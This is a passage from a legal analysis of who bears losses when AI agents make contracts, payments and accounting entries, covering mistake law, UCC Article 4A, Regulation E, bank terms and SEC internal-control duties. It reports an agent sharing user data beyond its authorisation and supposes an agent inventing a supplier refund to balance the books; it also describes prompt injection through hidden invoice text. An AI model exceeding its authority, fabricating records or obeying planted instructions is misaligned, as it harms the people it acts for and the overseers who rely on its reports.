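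Randomness is only part of the difficulty. Engineers can configure some AI models to always give the same output for the same input, which meets half of the court's description of deterministic software, but such a model can still produce a price that nobody chose.

The majority also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so a court could consider what the deployer's staff knew. That would work if an employee noticed a suspicious deal and let it go ahead. Usually nobody is watching, because the business bought the agent to avoid having staff do so. A company whose agent profited from someone else's obvious mistake could then truthfully say that none of its staff knew. The majority quoted the academics Low and Mik, who had warned that businesses using automated contracting must not become immune from mistake claims. Considering the programmer's knowledge prevents that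 immunity for fixed programs, but not for a model that chooses its own terms.

The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test is better suited to AI agents because it does not depend on what a programmer knew. A court can ask whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error, regardless of whether a person, a script or a model set it.

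### UNCITRAL's optional rule

Article 8 of the UN Model Law also looks at what the other party should have recognised. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. Under Article 8, however, the other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions are met:

- the business using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
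- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it.

A court decides what the business could reasonably have expected when the agent acted. It may consider the kind of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the parties' past dealings. Information about how the system works may also matter, although UNCITRAL recognises that the user may not have understood it. The delegates who prepared the rule had in mind surprises so serious that the business would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms.

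Article 8 refers to "the action", so it is better to ask whether the distributor could have expected this order at this price than whether it could have expected errors in general. A supplier could argue that no error by an AI agent is truly unexpected, since everyone knows that models make them. But on that reading, Article 8 would help almost nobody who used AI, even though UNCITRAL wrote it mainly with AI in mind.

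The rule covers errors in programming and transmission, interference by outsiders, and unexpected results from a system that is working as designed. When it applies, a business can deny that a contract exists or that a particular term is part of it. Article 8 does not determine who has to prove what. The burden of proof could decide a case, because the best evidence of what a supplier knew is in the supplier's own files.

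UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because existing law may already deal with unexpected output, and a separate rule could interfere with that law. Article 8 also treats similar errors differently. A buyer can use it if an agent writes the wrong price, but must rely on ordinary mistake law if a clerk types the wrong price into an email.

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Businesses can also settle the matter by contract. The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislators and businesses, is preparing terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which the Institute's governing bodies have not approved. Companies could include the terms in a framework contract for their future dealings, and an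 online marketplace could include them in its rules.

The party that uses an automated system ordinarily bears the legal effects of the system's actions. The contract may make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define as an action outside the parameters or purposes set by the contract, an action they could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the parameters or objectives set by the user. If a framework contract capped automated orders at $50,000, the distributor's order would be unexpected under the first definition, and the parties would not have to argue about what was reasonable.

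The parties then choose what happens after such an outcome:

| Option | Effect on the party using the system | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is not bound | None required |
| B | It may object to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and both parties may agree to release it | Prompt notice of the objection |
| C | It is not bound, but may choose to accept the action | Prompt notice of either choice |
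| D | It is not bound | Prompt notice, or it stays bound |

None of these options requires the other party to have known about the error. Options A, C and D can therefore release the distributor even if the supplier accepted the order in good faith and had already bought materials to fill it. This is much more favorable to the deployer than Article 8. Option C also lets the deployer keep the unexpected transactions it likes and reject the others. Option B protects the supplier best, because the distributor is released only if the supplier agrees. Option D is a reasonable compromise if the contract defines "prompt" in hours or days.

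Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner balance this leniency with duties. Where the contract sets parameters, each party must configure its system to match them, and warrants that it has done so. A distributor that forgot to set the $50,000 cap might not be bound by the order but could owe damages for breach of this warranty. The parties can also agree on which systems each may use. Under one version of that term, a party that uses a different system bears the effects of that system's actions, must compensate the other party for resulting losses and may lose the right to plead an unexpected outcome. If the contract approves only a particular version of an agent, a customer could face these consequences because its vendor updated the software.

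### Why the agent went wrong

Different failures can produce the same bad order, and one is that the agent misreads an instruction. If a manager writes "order ten of the usual", meaning ten boxes, and the agent orders ten pallets, the deployer's ambiguous wording helped cause the mistake. The supplier sees an ordinary order for pallets, so the deployer will have trouble getting out of it unless the quantity is plainly out of line with earlier orders.

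In other cases the instruction is clear but the model makes an error, for example by reading "48,000.0" as 480,000. This resembles a typing slip, and the law of mistake handles it reasonably well if the supplier had reason to notice the error.

An agent may also understand the task but exceed its limits. The newsletter of TinyFish, a software vendor, describes a study accepted for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The user had authorised only the subscription, but the agent also agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising because it had concluded that this was required. Between businesses, a limit on an agent is weak protection if the other side has not been told about it, just as the record company's unusual limit on its human agent did not bind the singers in *Kidd*. But if the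 distributor has told the supplier that its agent may not spend more than $50,000, the supplier has reason to know that something is wrong with a larger order.

Finally, someone may manipulate the agent by planting text in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to approve ten times the amount. If the supplier planted the instruction, the distributor can avoid the contract for fraud without any special rule about AI. If an outsider planted it, the supplier may be as innocent as the distributor. Article 8 covers interference by outsiders, but the distributor must still show that the supplier should have known.

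If a thief sends an order with stolen credentials, the distributor can deny that the order was its act, because the thief was not acting for it. Attribution is much harder to deny after a prompt injection, because the distributor's own agent sends the order using permissions that the distributor gave it. The distributor then needs another ground for avoiding the order.

### The defences proposed in 1999

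UETA's drafters had an opportunity to provide a defence for unexpected behaviour by an agent. According to TinyFish, in 1999 a preliminary working-group memorandum proposed that the law treat an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but let the user plead lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking or "unpredictable operation".

The final Act contains no such list, though some of the proposed defences survive in other forms. A business can dispute attribution by showing that a hacker sent the message, and a malfunction may lead to a claim under mistake law. The Act has no equivalent defence for unpredictable operation, so a business making that argument must also bring its case within ordinary mistake law.

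The best argument for these defences is that without them a careful business may suffer a large loss while the other side receives a windfall. Mance pointed out that an exchange could fail through nobody's fault, for example if a mouse ate through a cable. UNCITRAL based Article 8 on the similar idea that a party should not bear the risk of messages its system generated in a way it could not reasonably have anticipated.

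The main objection to letting a deployer plead ignorance of what its agent did is that the other party cannot see inside the deployer's software. TinyFish reports that the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin oppose this plea because contract law is based on outward conduct, not private intentions. The deployer also chose the agent and could have limited its spending or required a person to approve large orders. TinyFish also mentions the view that tort law may suit highly uncertain bargaining by agents better than contract law does.

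A defence based only on unpredictable operation would be too broad. Unpredictability is a normal feature of AI agents, so almost any contract they made would be open to challenge. A defence based on malfunction would be narrower, but it would still put the loss on a supplier that had no way to detect the fault. Article 8 largely avoids this problem by also requiring the deployer to prove that the other party knew or should have known of the error. A supplier that recognised the error has little claim to protection for having relied on the order.

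### The $480,000 order

The distributor's remedy depends on how its order went wrong. Suppose first that the supplier quoted $48,000 for 100 machine parts and the agent accepted at $480,000 for the same 100 parts. Under section 10 of UETA, the distributor can avoid the order if the supplier skipped an agreed check that would have caught the figure. Otherwise, it must rely on mistake law. Its case there is good because the price was basic to the deal, the error cost it $432,000, and the supplier's own quotation gave the supplier reason to know of the mistake. The hardest element to show is that the distributor did not bear the risk of the mistake, because it let the agent accept and pay without review.

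Article 8 would probably lead to the same result. The distributor could not reasonably have expected to pay ten times the quoted price, and the supplier should have realised this. The distributor would not have to show that its managers held a mistaken belief or that it did not bear the risk. But an American court would have no reason to apply Article 8 unless the parties had put a similar term in their contract.

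Under the Singapore Court of Appeal's approach, the result would depend on how the supplier handled the order. If a sales clerk saw the acceptance, the court could consider what the clerk knew. If a fixed program processed it, the majority would ask whether the programmer had set out to exploit mistaken buyers. That is unlikely, so the distributor would probably lose. The distributor would at least have a better argument than Quoine's customers had that the mistake concerned a term, because its own agent did not work as intended. If the supplier also used an AI agent, the court could not tell from the majority's rule whose knowledge to examine. Under Mance's test, the distributor would probably win in all three situations, since any reasonable trader would see that the price was wrong.

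Suppose instead that the agent ordered 1,000 parts at the correct price of $480 each. Unless the quantity is far larger than in the distributor's earlier orders, the supplier has no reason to know of the error, and the distributor would probably lose under ordinary mistake law, Article 8 and both Singapore tests. A cap in a framework contract with the Institute's Option D could still release the distributor if it gave notice promptly.

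In either version, the distributor should object as soon as anyone there notices the error. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer who could have corrected an agent's error and chose not to has arguably adopted the transaction. Using or reselling the parts would weaken the distributor's case further. Avoiding the contract would undo the whole order, so the distributor would have to return all the parts and reorder any it needs. It would also have to recover its money, which is a separate problem once the payment has left the bank.

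## Who authorised the payment

Even if the supplier contract were cancelled, the distributor would recover its $480,000 only if the supplier repaid it or the bank refunded it. Whether the bank must refund it depends first on the kind of account the money came from. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wires and similar transfers that businesses send. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Article 4A does not apply to a transfer if the federal Act governs any part of it.

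A business may have to bear the loss from a payment it never authorised if its bank checked the order properly. A consumer usually bears only a small part of such a loss, but can lose this protection by giving someone else access to the account. An AI agent needs credentials to make payments, and giving it those credentials can leave either a business or a consumer bearing the loss.

### Business accounts under Article 4A

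In Article 4A, a *payment order* is an instruction to a bank to pay someone. Under section 4A-202(a), an order binds the business named as its sender if the business authorised it or agency law makes the business answerable for it. Software cannot be an agent under agency law, so a bank would instead argue that the business itself authorised the payments when it gave a program its payment credentials and told it to pay suppliers. The argument is strong for an ordinary invoice, even one the program misreads. It is weaker if the business allowed the program only to prepare payments and the program found a way to release them.

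The bank may not have to win that argument. Under section 4A-202(b), an order that passes an agreed security procedure is effective as the customer's order "whether or not authorized", on two conditions:

- the procedure is a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorised orders;
- the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure, along with any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept.

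Under UETA, passing a security procedure is only evidence of who sent a message. Under Article 4A it can decide the case.

Commercial reasonableness is a question of law. A court considers the customer's stated wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the other security procedures the bank offered, and those that similar banks and customers use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a builder's stolen credentials to send a series of payments that the bank's own software had scored as unusually risky. Nobody at the bank acted on the scores, and a federal appeals court held the procedure unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court ruled for the bank after thieves took $440,000 from a customer that had declined dual control, under which one user enters a payment and another approves it.

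Dual control protects a business only if the two logins are used by two people, or at least subject to two independent checks. If the distributor gives its agent both logins, the bank can follow the procedure correctly while nobody reviews the payment. A written instruction to the bank is safer. If the distributor tells the bank in writing not to accept orders above $50,000 without phoning the finance director, the bank must comply, unless the instruction conflicts with their written agreement or arrives too late to act on. A limit set only in the agent's instructions does not restrict the bank.

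Section 4A-203 gives the customer another way out when an order was unauthorised but passed the procedure. The customer must prove that neither of these people caused the order, directly or indirectly:

- a person it had entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure;
- a person who gained access to its transmitting facilities, or who obtained information that helped to breach the procedure from a source it controlled.

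Whether the customer was careless is irrelevant. The accountant counts as a person entrusted with duties, although the agent does not, and the word "indirectly" is probably broad enough to cover an employee who connected the agent to the bank. An outsider who hijacks the agent through prompt injection has arguably gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities. A business whose agent holds its banking credentials will therefore find this defence hard to prove.

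Section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the money with interest if the order was neither authorised nor effective under these rules, or if section 4A-203 makes it unenforceable. The customer loses the interest but keeps the refund if it fails to take ordinary care to spot the payment and report it within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. Under section 4A-505, the customer also loses the refund if it does not object within a year of that notification.

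The parties generally cannot contract out of these protections. In a version of Citibank's *Terms & Conditions* that predates its November 2026 clause on AI agents, customers confirm that the bank's security controls are "commercially reasonable and appropriate for you", but a court would still have to decide whether they are. The same version makes business customers responsible for unauthorised access with their codes by employees or third parties. Under Article 4A, the bank could not use that term to keep the money if it had skipped its own security procedure.

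### Errors in a payment order

Section 4A-205 covers genuine orders that mistakenly name the wrong payee, repeat an earlier order or state a higher amount than the sender intended. It applies only if the sender used a security procedure for detecting errors, and many procedures check only the sender's identity. The sender must prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error if it had followed it too. If so, a sender that overstated the amount owes only what it intended to pay, and the bank has to pursue the payee for the rest.

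The word "intended" is harder to apply when an agent makes the payment. A clerk who types an extra zero knows the intended figure, which is usually also on an invoice. If an agent misreads the invoice, books the wrong figure and pays it, the bank can argue that the order matched the business's records and contained no error. The better reading is that the business is the sender, so a court should consider what its people meant to pay. The business will need a quotation, a purchase order or an approval to prove what they meant.

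Errors can also arise between the AI agent and the bank. Under section 4A-206, an outside communication system that passes an order to the bank counts as the sender's agent for that purpose, and the terms it transmits are the terms of the order. If the distributor's software correctly records $48,000 and a vendor's payment platform sends $480,000, the distributor is bound by the larger figure, though it may have a claim against the vendor.

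### Payroll and supplier batches

Businesses often send payroll and supplier payments in batches through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, whose rules come from an association called Nacha. The *originator* of an entry is the business that authorises its bank to send it, directly or through an intermediary. The distributor therefore originates its payroll even if an agent prepares the file and a payroll company submits it. A company that submits entries for others under its own agreement with a bank is a *third-party sender* and has separate duties. An AI vendor that only supplies software would not normally be a third-party sender, but one that submits its customers' payments under its own agreement with a bank could be.

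The originator's bank warrants to the receiving bank that each entry is properly authorised, and usually passes that risk to the originator by contract. In 2026 Nacha began requiring business originators to have risk-based procedures for identifying payments induced by fraud. A business would find that duty difficult to meet if its agent paid any plausible invoice it received.

An originator may reverse an entry if it is a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient, had the wrong amount or, in certain cases, had the wrong date. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original entry settles, and the originator must make a reasonable attempt to notify the recipient. The reversal must match the original amount, so the distributor would have to reverse the full $480,000 and send $48,000 separately. Nacha prohibits reversals made because a business regrets a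 purchase or lacks the funds to cover it. If an agent buys unwanted goods at the agreed price, the amount is correct, so the business cannot reverse the payment on that ground. Even a proper reversal may fail if the recipient has already spent the money.

Payroll also falls into a gap between the two legal regimes. Employees' accounts are consumer accounts, so the federal Act governs part of an ACH direct deposit and Article 4A does not apply. But Regulation E's limits on unauthorised transfers protect the worker against withdrawals, not an employer whose agent sent the wrong pay. The official comment to section 4A-108 suggests that courts might apply Article 4A's principles by analogy. Otherwise, the employer has to rely on its agreement with the bank and on Nacha's reversal rules. Its liability to workers for unpaid wages is a separate matter.

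### Consumer accounts under Regulation E

Under Regulation E, an electronic fund transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the access device to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device can be a card, a code or another means of access, including a username and password.

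For transfers that meet the definition, the consumer's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report the problem:

- $50 if they report a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning of the loss;
- $500 if they take longer;
- no fixed limit on transfers that occur more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, if the consumer has still not reported it and earlier notice would have prevented them.

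In court, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. A consumer's carelessness does not raise the caps, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. The Act also bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it.

The regulation's drafters wrote the exception for furnished access with human beings in mind. The official interpretation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they notify the bank. "Person" in Regulation E means a natural person or an organisation, so an AI agent is not a person to whom anyone can furnish a password. There are two plausible ways to apply the rule:

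- If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it was never unauthorised.
- If a company operates the agent, the company is a person that received the access device, so the exception applies.

Both leave the consumer with the loss when an agent misunderstands or exceeds its instructions. The consumer could argue that a program acts for neither the consumer nor the company when it does something nobody requested, but the definition requires a *person* to have initiated the transfer, and on that theory nobody did.

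The situation is different if a thief steals the password from the company that runs the agent and empties the account. The thief is a person without actual authority, and the consumer gets no benefit and never gave the thief anything. The transfer therefore appears to be unauthorised, and the caps should apply, however unwise the consumer was to share the password. Prompt injection is a harder case because the attacker never obtains the password, so the bank can argue that the transfer came from the agent the consumer had given access. But the official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the access device through fraud, and a court might extend that rule to cases where someone controlled the device through fraud.

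### The banks' restrictions and new terms

A public dispute over the exception for furnished access began after Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) described restrictions that three of the largest US banks had announced by 19 October. JPMorgan Chase would block outside agents until it had built its own protective tools. Bank of America was limiting their access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorised. Citi barred them from logging in or carrying out transactions, although customers could still give certain open-banking providers read-only access. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that four big banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

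Blocking agents is difficult because an agent with a customer's password can look much like the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks were detecting unvetted agents in customers' accounts. Many customers had handed over their usernames and passwords, contrary to the banks' terms.

In November, banks began to specify who pays. 송 (2026), a Korean journalist, gives the fullest account of Citi's new clause in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. If a customer gives an outside agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even when the agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its limits. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against the customer's instructions. If the login leaks to another person or agent, Citi treats their actions as authorised too. The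 clause makes an exception where applicable law provides otherwise.

PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and that week Citizens Bank warned customers by email that they were responsible for everything their AI assistants did. Under a version of its *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* from before the email, a customer who shared a password with a third party was already responsible for that party's payments "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization".

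Wells Fargo also built on existing language. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, treats transactions by a customer's representatives, "including those you did not want or intend", as authorised by the customer. It defines a representative as a person, so a customer could argue that software was not covered. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) weakens that argument. From 24 November, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block such tools. The agreement covers the bank's online services for both businesses and consumers.

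The banks have given several reasons. According to Albu, JPMorgan cited the risk of thousands of "rogue agents", while Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account and worried that customers might be unable to trace funds an agent had moved. Citi told reporters it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing credentials. These are real problems, but the banks also have a commercial interest. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If the three banks had to pay 3 percent to keep agents from moving this money to accounts that pay interest, it would cost them about $47 billion a year.

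The consumer-protection objection is that a bank cannot define a theft as the customer's own transaction. As 송 explains, drawing on the news site Startup Fortune, a term that treats every transfer as authorised removes those transfers from Regulation E's protection before any dispute begins. The objection is weaker against the terms on agents that make mistakes or exceed their limits, since Regulation E already puts most of those losses on the customer. It is much stronger against Citi's term on leaked logins. If Regulation E treats the thief's transfer as unauthorised, the Act's ban on waivers should prevent Citi from enforcing that term against a consumer, and Citi's exception for applicable law may lead to the same result. The term could still discourage customers from making valid claims. Business customers cannot use Regulation E and would have to rely on the limits in Article 4A.

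Regulators have said little in public. Albu reports that bank executives contacted the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment, and that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. According to 송, no US agency had taken a public position by 21 November, and no court or regulator appeared to have tested how the official interpretation applies to AI agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers see the conditions for litigation. At a banking conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney proposed putting the loss on AI providers whose software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

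### Signed payment mandates

The same conference panel discussed a practical difficulty: a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer allowed. Payment mandates try to provide that missing evidence. A mandate is a digital record of a user's permission, signed with a cryptographic key so that others can check who approved it and whether anyone has changed it. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, initially with card payments in mind. Its first version used three kinds of mandate:

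| Mandate | What it records | When the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy, with limits such as price and time | Before the agent shops alone |
| Cart | The exact goods, seller and price | At checkout, if the user is present |
| Payment | The payment details, that an agent took part, and whether the user was present | As part of the purchase, for the card network and the user's bank |

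With a cart mandate, the seller signs its offer and the user then signs the same cart, so neither can easily dispute the price later. When the user is absent, the agent has to find a purchase that fits the intent mandate. The seller, network or bank can check that the user's key produced the signature, that the mandate has not expired and that the amount is below the cap. If the bank receives only the payment mandate at first, it may need to obtain the others when a customer disputes the purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers consider such protocols because sellers can otherwise misjudge how much authority an agent has.

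A valid mandate cannot show that the agent chose well. Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy a reliable printer for up to $300, and it pays $299 for a poor one because a seller planted misleading text on its website. A computer can confirm that the signature, date and price are valid, but it cannot verify "reliable" in the same way. A mandate also cannot prove that the user understood how much freedom it gave the agent. It may even hurt the user in a dispute, because it is good evidence that the agent had actual authority to do anything within its limits.

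The user's rights also depend on the type of card. A debit card purchase falls under Regulation E, whose definition of an unauthorised transfer concerns who had authority to move the money. Credit card users have separate federal rights to dispute charges for goods that a seller did not deliver as agreed, which can help even when the purchase was authorised. Neither set of rules generally entitles users to a refund just because an agent picked a worse product than they would have.

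For business transfers, a mandate could serve as an Article 4A security procedure if the customer and bank agreed to this. The bank might then have to reject orders outside the signed limits, and the customer would find it very hard to deny responsibility for orders within them.

### The $480,000 payment

If the distributor's agent wired the money from a business account, using the accountant's login and the security procedure the bank required, Article 4A applies. The distributor had given the agent the job of paying suppliers, so a court would probably find the order authorised under section 4A-202(a) even though the figure was wrong. That finding would defeat a refund claim under section 4A-204, however weak the bank's security was.

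If the agent had permission only to draft payments, the distributor could argue that the order was unauthorised. The bank would answer that the order passed the agreed procedure. The distributor might then argue that the procedure was commercially unreasonable, especially if the distributor had never paid a supplier more than $60,000 and the bank had offered no second approval or callback for large transfers. If the procedure was reasonable, section 4A-203 would be little help to the distributor, because the order came from its own agent through its own accountant's login.

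The distributor's strongest argument is under section 4A-205. If the bank had agreed to phone the finance director about any payment above $100,000 but did not, the distributor could argue that the call would have revealed the error. If the argument succeeded, the distributor would owe the bank only $48,000, and the bank would have to seek the other $432,000 from the supplier. The argument fails if the agreed check was an email to an inbox that the agent itself answers, because the agent would probably have confirmed its own figure.

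The distributor must also take ordinary care to find the error and tell the bank within a reasonable time, again no more than 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. Otherwise it may have to compensate the bank for losses the delay caused. An agent that reconciles the account may miss the error because the payment matches the entry the agent made in the ledger.

The distributor can also ask the bank to cancel the wire. Once the bank has accepted the order, cancelling it generally needs that bank's consent, and once the supplier's bank has accepted, the grounds for cancelling are narrow. One is that the supplier received more than the distributor owed it, which depends on whether the contract binds at $480,000. If the agent had paid by ACH, the distributor could try a reversal within five banking days. Unless the bank ignored an error check it had agreed with the distributor, it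 will probably owe nothing, and the distributor will have to recover the $432,000 from the supplier or from whoever supplied the agent.

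## Accounting entries: the company, its officers and internal control

The distributor's accounts must reflect the $480,000 payment and everything else its agent did. If the distributor's shares trade on a stock exchange, US securities law makes the company responsible for accurate books and adequate controls, forbids anyone to falsify the books, and requires the top two officers to certify the results.

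### The company's two duties

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the text that Justia reproduces, such a company must keep books that "in reasonable detail" accurately and fairly reflect its transactions and what it does with its assets. It must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

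- transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation;
- the company records them in a way that lets it prepare proper financial statements and account for its assets;
- nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation;
- staff compare the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and act on any difference.

"Reasonable" here means what would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. As the law firm Nossaman explains in *'Knowingly' Vague*, the duty to keep accurate books has no materiality threshold, so a false entry can violate it even if it affects no public filing.

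The two duties apply differently to the distributor's order. The agent booked $480,000, and the distributor did accept and pay that price, so the entry describes what happened. Its accountants would still have to ask whether parts worth $48,000 can stay in inventory at $480,000. The weakness is in the controls, because nobody in management authorised the price and nothing stopped the agent from paying it. If the agent had paid the correct $48,000 but booked $480,000, the books would be wrong.

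The SEC does not have to prove intent to enforce either duty against the company. A federal court in Georgia held this in *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983). World-Wide Coin, a rare-coin dealer, went from more than 40 employees to three in about two years, according to the opinion on vLex. One salesperson could appraise a coin, buy it with a cheque he had drawn himself, count it into inventory, value it and sell it, without anyone reviewing any step. An agent with access to purchasing, the ledger and the bank can do much the same thing far more often.

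Still, not every wrong entry breaks the law. The statute requires reasonable detail and reasonable assurance, and the SEC said in a 1981 policy statement that it would not pursue inadvertent bookkeeping mistakes. An isolated misread invoice fits that description. The same misreading across 3,000 invoices, with no check that could have caught it, suggests an inadequate system more than an inadvertent mistake.

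Mayer Brown (2017) argued that the controls duty covers only accounting matters, not every internal control a company uses to run its business. In 2024 a federal court in New York took a similar view when it rejected the SEC's claim that the software company SolarWinds had violated this duty through poor cybersecurity. Weak security around an agent that answers customers' questions may therefore fall outside section 13(b)(2). An agent that posts entries or pays suppliers is different, because access to it gives access to the company's books and money.

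### Falsification and certification

Section 13(b)(5) forbids anyone to *knowingly* falsify the company's books, circumvent its accounting controls or fail to implement them. Breaching section 13(b)(2) is a crime only if the person also knowingly did one of these things. Rule 13b2-1, which the SEC adopted in 1979, goes further in civil cases. It forbids anyone to "directly or indirectly" falsify an accounting record or cause someone else to do so (Deloitte, *Regulation 13b-2*). The rule omits "knowingly", and courts ask instead whether the person acted reasonably.

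The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added personal duties for officers. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also certify, without that qualification about knowledge, that they are responsible for internal controls and have designed and evaluated them. An officer who certifies this without having had anyone evaluate the agent cannot rely on ignorance as a defense.

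Section 404 requires management to assess in an annual report how effective the company's internal control was "as of the end of the most recent fiscal year" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). Outside auditors must give their own opinion on those controls at larger companies, but many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt. Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

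Executives can also lose pay for errors that were nobody's fault. Under stock exchange rules required by SEC Rule 10D-1, a listed company that restates its accounts because of a material error must recover any excess bonus its executives received because of the wrong figures. If an agent's errors inflated profits, this applies even to executives who did not know about the agent.

| Rule | Who answers | State of mind required |
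|---|---|---|
| Section 13(b)(2) | The company | None |
| Section 13(b)(5) | Any person | Knowledge |
| Rule 13b2-1 | Any person | Unreasonable conduct is enough |
| Section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Knowledge for statements about the figures, but not for those about controls |
| Section 404 | Management | None |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Knowledge or wilfulness |
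| Rule 10D-1 | Executive officers, who repay bonuses | None |

### When only the software "knew"

Suppose an agent cannot reconcile the bank account at month-end, so it invents a $9,200 supplier refund to close the gap. Its working notes record that it found no such refund. A clerk who did this would have knowingly falsified the books.

Section 13(b)(5) applies to a "person", which the Exchange Act defines as a human being, a company or a government body, so it does not apply to software. A company can act knowingly, but courts determine what it knew from what its people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury combine what several employees each knew. If no employee knew anything, there is no knowledge to combine, and an unopened file of the agent's notes does not count as an employee's knowledge. On these facts, probably nobody violated section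 13(b)(5), although the company may still have breached section 13(b)(2).

That changes as soon as a person finds out. If the controller sees the invented refund in an exception report and leaves it in the books, her own knowledge can be used against her. Criminal law also treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge, so a finance chief who believes the agent is inventing entries is not protected by switching off the reports to avoid confirming it. Rule 13b2-1 could apply even before anyone knows about a particular entry. Someone who gives an agent unrestricted posting rights after a warning that it fabricates entries has arguably "caused" the falsification by acting unreasonably.

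The majority's rule in *Quoine* left a similar gap. The gap matters less in accounting, where it mostly affects criminal liability, because the company's main duties do not depend on anyone's knowledge.

### Private companies

A private company with no SEC reporting duties has no obligations under section 13(b) or sections 302 and 404. It must still keep records that support its tax returns, and its lenders usually require accurate financial statements by contract. State law may also make it a crime to falsify business records. ACFE Insights' *Falsifying Business Records* lists typical forms, including making false entries, deleting true ones and preventing someone from making a true entry, and links them to intent to defraud. An agent's unprompted error lacks that intent, so any dispute at a private distributor would mostly be with its lender, its tax authority or its owners.

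### How an agent strains internal control

Accountants divide work so that one person cannot both make an error and hide it. If one agent prepares, approves and posts an entry, the software may show three completed steps even though no one has independently checked the entry.

*AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting system, uses access rights to prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. That is a sound minimum, but it doesn't guarantee an independent check. If the same model fills both roles, the approver may misread an invoice in the same way as the preparer. Different models can also make the same mistake. In tests reported in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area in one new lease as the total for the whole company. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1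 both posted an incorrect cost variance taken from the same source.

COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI would also separate the power to configure an agent from the power to approve its work. Someone who can raise an agent's posting limit can approve thousands of future entries with one change. SAP's Financial Closing Assistant already lets customers set how much autonomy each agent has in tasks such as posting journals.

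Updates are a less visible problem, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and alter how a customer's control behaves with no entry in the customer's change log. In a conventional accounting system, a programmer who changes an approval rule has to file a request, test the change and get sign-off. In an example from COSO, a legal team used software to find clauses in supplier contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition component made it less accurate, and the team noticed through its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. COSO advises companies to place prompts, thresholds and data connections under formal change control, and to reassess risk before a vendor's change takes effect. This reassessment depends on a contract that obliges the vendor to give notice of changes.

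Public companies have another reason to insist on notice of updates. Each quarter they must disclose any change in internal control over financial reporting that has materially affected it or is reasonably likely to, and they cannot judge whether an update meets that test if they do not know it happened.

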